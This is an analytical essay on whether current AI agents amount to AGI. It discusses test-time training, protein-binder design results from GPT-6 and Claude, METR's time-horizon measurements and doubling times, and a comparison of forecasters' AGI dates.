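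Changing the weights during use is possible in principle. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights while it works on a problem, was a breakthrough in the Foundation's 2024 contest, scoring 53.5% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Such systems typically adapt to one puzzle and then discard the change. An agent that works like an employee would have to accumulate thousands of changes without damaging what it already knew or reinforcing its own mistakes.

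Companies can also collect records of successful work and train the next model on them. The model then learns from experience, but only every few months, and it usually learns the same lessons for every customer. That may be enough for a common job, but not for an office where the important knowledge is about one client and changes every week. Of the arguments against sufficiency, this one identifies the clearest gap, because it concerns something current agents visibly don't do. It doesn't show that the gap is deep, though, and good engineering might close it quickly.

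### Dense knowledge and a reliable check

The ARC Prize Foundation is more specific about what is missing. It says reasoning models depend on dense knowledge of a field and exact feedback on their answers. Because people have to gather that knowledge and build the verifiers that provide the feedback, *ARC-AGI-3* describes models as "bottlenecked by human intelligence". The Foundation expects companies to automate one field after another, starting with those where the investment pays.

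The two conditions describe where automation works. To show that agents fall short of AGI, the Foundation also needs to show that automation fails wherever either condition is missing. Protein design can test that claim, because the real check on a design is a laboratory experiment that takes weeks, so an agent cannot run it thousands of times while it thinks.

A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target protein, which is how many medicines work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced binders for five human targets. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 used reasoning and ordinary code to propose the three-dimensional shapes. A specialist model then wrote the amino acid sequence for each shape, and two others filtered the candidates. OpenAI's partner Onava made 322 of the designs,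 and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型*, compares this with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialist design model. The comparison is loose because the two projects used different sets of targets. Success also varied widely by target within OpenAI's experiment. IL-17A accounted for 18 of the 35 binders, and TrkA for one. If the designs were split equally, at about 64 per target, the success rates were 28% for IL-17A and under 2% for TrkA.

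Even a low rate can be useful when a laboratory tests many designs at once. If each design has a 10.9% chance of binding, independently of the others, the chance of at least one binder among 30 is

1 − 0.891³⁰ ≈ 0.97.

At the rate for TrkA it is only about 37%. Laboratory tests then verify the repeated attempts. They give the model no feedback while it is designing, but they can still identify the few designs that work.

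Anthropic had reported higher rates in August in *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026). Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound, compared with the usual 10–15% in such projects, and Claude found binders for 14 of 15 targets. On one target, 40% of Claude Mythos Preview's designs bound, compared with 3.7% of the entries in an earlier competition. But Claude relied on specialist models even more heavily than GPT-6.2 did, because it also used them to generate the structures. Horsman's *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (2026) attributes the success to how well Claude coordinated these models, and highlights the 30,000-token prompt, which explained which tools to use, how they fail and which scores to trust.

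More computation may have helped too. Mythos Preview's success rate was 26.7% when it worked on all its targets in one 48-hour session, and 35.1% when it had a separate 24-hour session for each. The separate sessions allowed up to 2,500 H100 hours per target, compared with roughly 900 in the shared session. The model could also focus on one target at a time, and the two sets of targets differed slightly, so the extra computation may not explain the whole gain.

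These experiments count against the idea that feedback has to be exact, because software scores guided the search even though most of the designs that passed did not bind. They do much less to weaken the idea that dense knowledge is needed, because protein science has large public collections of structures, good specialist tools and experts who can write down their methods. OpenAI notes that memorized structures may have raised some of its computer-based scores, though not the laboratory results. Claude did find binders for two targets chosen because they were too new for published successes to help, but all 90 of its designs failed against a bacterial protein that has little for a binder to attach to.

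Binding is also only an early step towards a medicine. OpenAI published no data on how tightly its proteins bind, how potent they are or whether they are toxic, and finding out whether a drug helps patients takes far longer than measuring any of these. Anthropic itself observes that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where checking is fairly fast. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) had made the same point about biology's slower progress compared with mathematics. The Foundation's limit therefore seems right in a weaker form, which is that an agent gains less from iterating when checks are slower and vaguer.

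### Measuring tasks in human time

Forecasters who expect AGI soon mostly start from what agents can already do, and the measure they use most is METR's time horizon. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the procedure. METR collects tasks, has skilled people do them to find out how long they take, and runs each model about eight times on each. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the model's results. In simplified notation, if a task takes a person time *t*, the curve gives the model a chance of success of

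1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ),

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. If *b* is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long. A horizon of 16 hours doesn't mean that a model works for 16 hours, since it may finish much sooner than a person would.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated how long the horizon takes to double:

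| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Part of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. With the new set of tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new set is better but says it probably measures a slightly different trend.

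### Running out of long tasks

The revision still contained only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. A few months later, that was not enough to measure a new model precisely. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

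The interval is wide because fitting the curve requires tasks that the model fails. If a model succeeds at nearly everything, its horizon depends on a handful of the longest tasks, and a few lucky runs can move the estimate by days. One commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat* describes METR's measure as three benchmarks in one, and says models had mastered the first, a set of very basic tasks, by about GPT-4 and the second by about GPT-5. According to the post itself, it is plausible that METR will be able to tell whether the next year's models make people ten times as productive, but not whether their horizon exceeds 200 hours.

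Outsiders have tried to get round the problem with other evidence. *Over eight months of progress in two* took the jump in Mythos Preview's score on an index that combines many benchmarks, and converted it into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon. Starting from about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, that gives

12 × 2^2.86 ≈ 87 hours.

This is well above METR's whole interval, though METR tested an early version. The conversion also assumes that the index and the horizon keep rising together. They did for earlier models, but it is hard to confirm that they still do once the horizon can no longer be measured well. The later estimate of 15–40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra is for answers without any written reasoning, so it cannot be added to METR's series.

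Longer horizons also don't imply reliable work. In April 2026, a commenter on *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* put the best public models' horizon at a bit over an hour for 80% success, about a tenth of the 12 hours for 50%. The 50% horizon may be enough for an employer who can easily check the results, but one who can't, or for whom a failure is expensive, needs a success rate well above 80%.

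### From a trend to a date

Extending the trend is simple arithmetic. Suppose the best horizon was 16 hours in mid-March 2026, a working month is 167 hours and a working year is 2,000. The month needs 3.4 more doublings and the year needs 7:

| Doubling time | Horizon of a working month | Horizon of a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
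| 196 days | January 2028 | December 2029 |

The choice of doubling time changes the second date by about two years. How either date relates to AGI is more uncertain, because METR's tasks come from software and research, where answers are fairly easy to check.

*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forecast from early 2026, combines the trend with an expected slowdown. It attributes much of the recent speed to companies scaling up reinforcement learning, and that growth cannot continue at the same rate. Suppose a company uses 99 units of computation for other training and 1 for reinforcement learning. Increasing the 1 to 10 raises the total by only 9%. The next tenfold increase roughly doubles the total, and the one after that multiplies it by more than five. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the computation, it can grow only as fast as the total.

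The forecast's best guess was that doubling times would return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. Horizons would still be about ten times as long as they would have been without the period of faster growth. If the fast pace instead lasted through 2027, horizons would reach about six months in early 2028. According to the forecast, this would double the speed of AI companies' own research and lead to systems beyond human level in 2028 or 2029. The median forecast for AGI was three years away, or about 2029.

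AGI forecasts often cluster either before 2030 or long after because progress has depended on companies buying far more chips every year. After about 2030, another such increase would cost trillions of dollars. If AGI had not arrived by then, it would depend on slower gains in efficiency.

Time horizons, the best available measure, do not show clearly whether the slowdown has started. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours. If Mythos Preview's was 16 hours in mid-March, the doubling time between them was about 70 days, shorter than in any of METR's trends. If it was 8.5 hours, the bottom of the interval, the doubling time was about 160 days. One reader commenting on the forecast argued that the 80% horizons already looked like a single jump from reinforcement learning followed by a return to the earlier rate.

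### What the forecasts depend on

Sceptical forecasters dispute the trend's relevance more than the trend itself. LeCun said in April that within five years people might, "at the very best", be convinced that they were on a good path towards human-level AI. He thinks that longer horizons for language-model agents bring AGI no closer, and that the date depends on when somebody makes a new method work.

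| Source | AGI date | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Google | Already here, since the first language models | AGI means breadth, without a test of novelty or autonomy |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Already here, in September 2026 | His personal view of what GPT-6 Astra can do |
| *METR Time Horizons* | Median of about 2029 | Agents keep improving on longer tasks, and those tasks represent other work |
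| Brown University, reporting LeCun | After April 2031 | Language models only manipulate language, and world models need a new approach |
| ARC Prize Foundation | Not yet, with no date | Models need dense knowledge and exact feedback for each field |

Some forecasts about specific abilities have already proved much too slow. Just before Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the forecast on Metaculus, a site that combines many people's predictions, was that it would be solved in about 2035. Models' time horizon when they don't write out their steps also grew faster than the researchers who measure it had forecast.

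These misses are a good reason to distrust confident claims that a particular task is years away. They are weaker evidence about AGI as a whole, because both concern tasks with clear answers and because people remember forecasts that were too pessimistic better than those that were too optimistic. LeCun draws the opposite lesson from the longer history of AI research, which for 70 years has always turned out to be harder than researchers expected.

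Forecasters who accept that iterating agents supply what models lack will watch how quickly the length of tasks agents can complete grows, and should expect AGI within a few years. Another doubling of that length will be little evidence to those who think agents lack a world model or lasting memory. Both groups would learn more from seeing whether agents can improve as they do work that takes months to check, such as running a small business or a research programme in biology.
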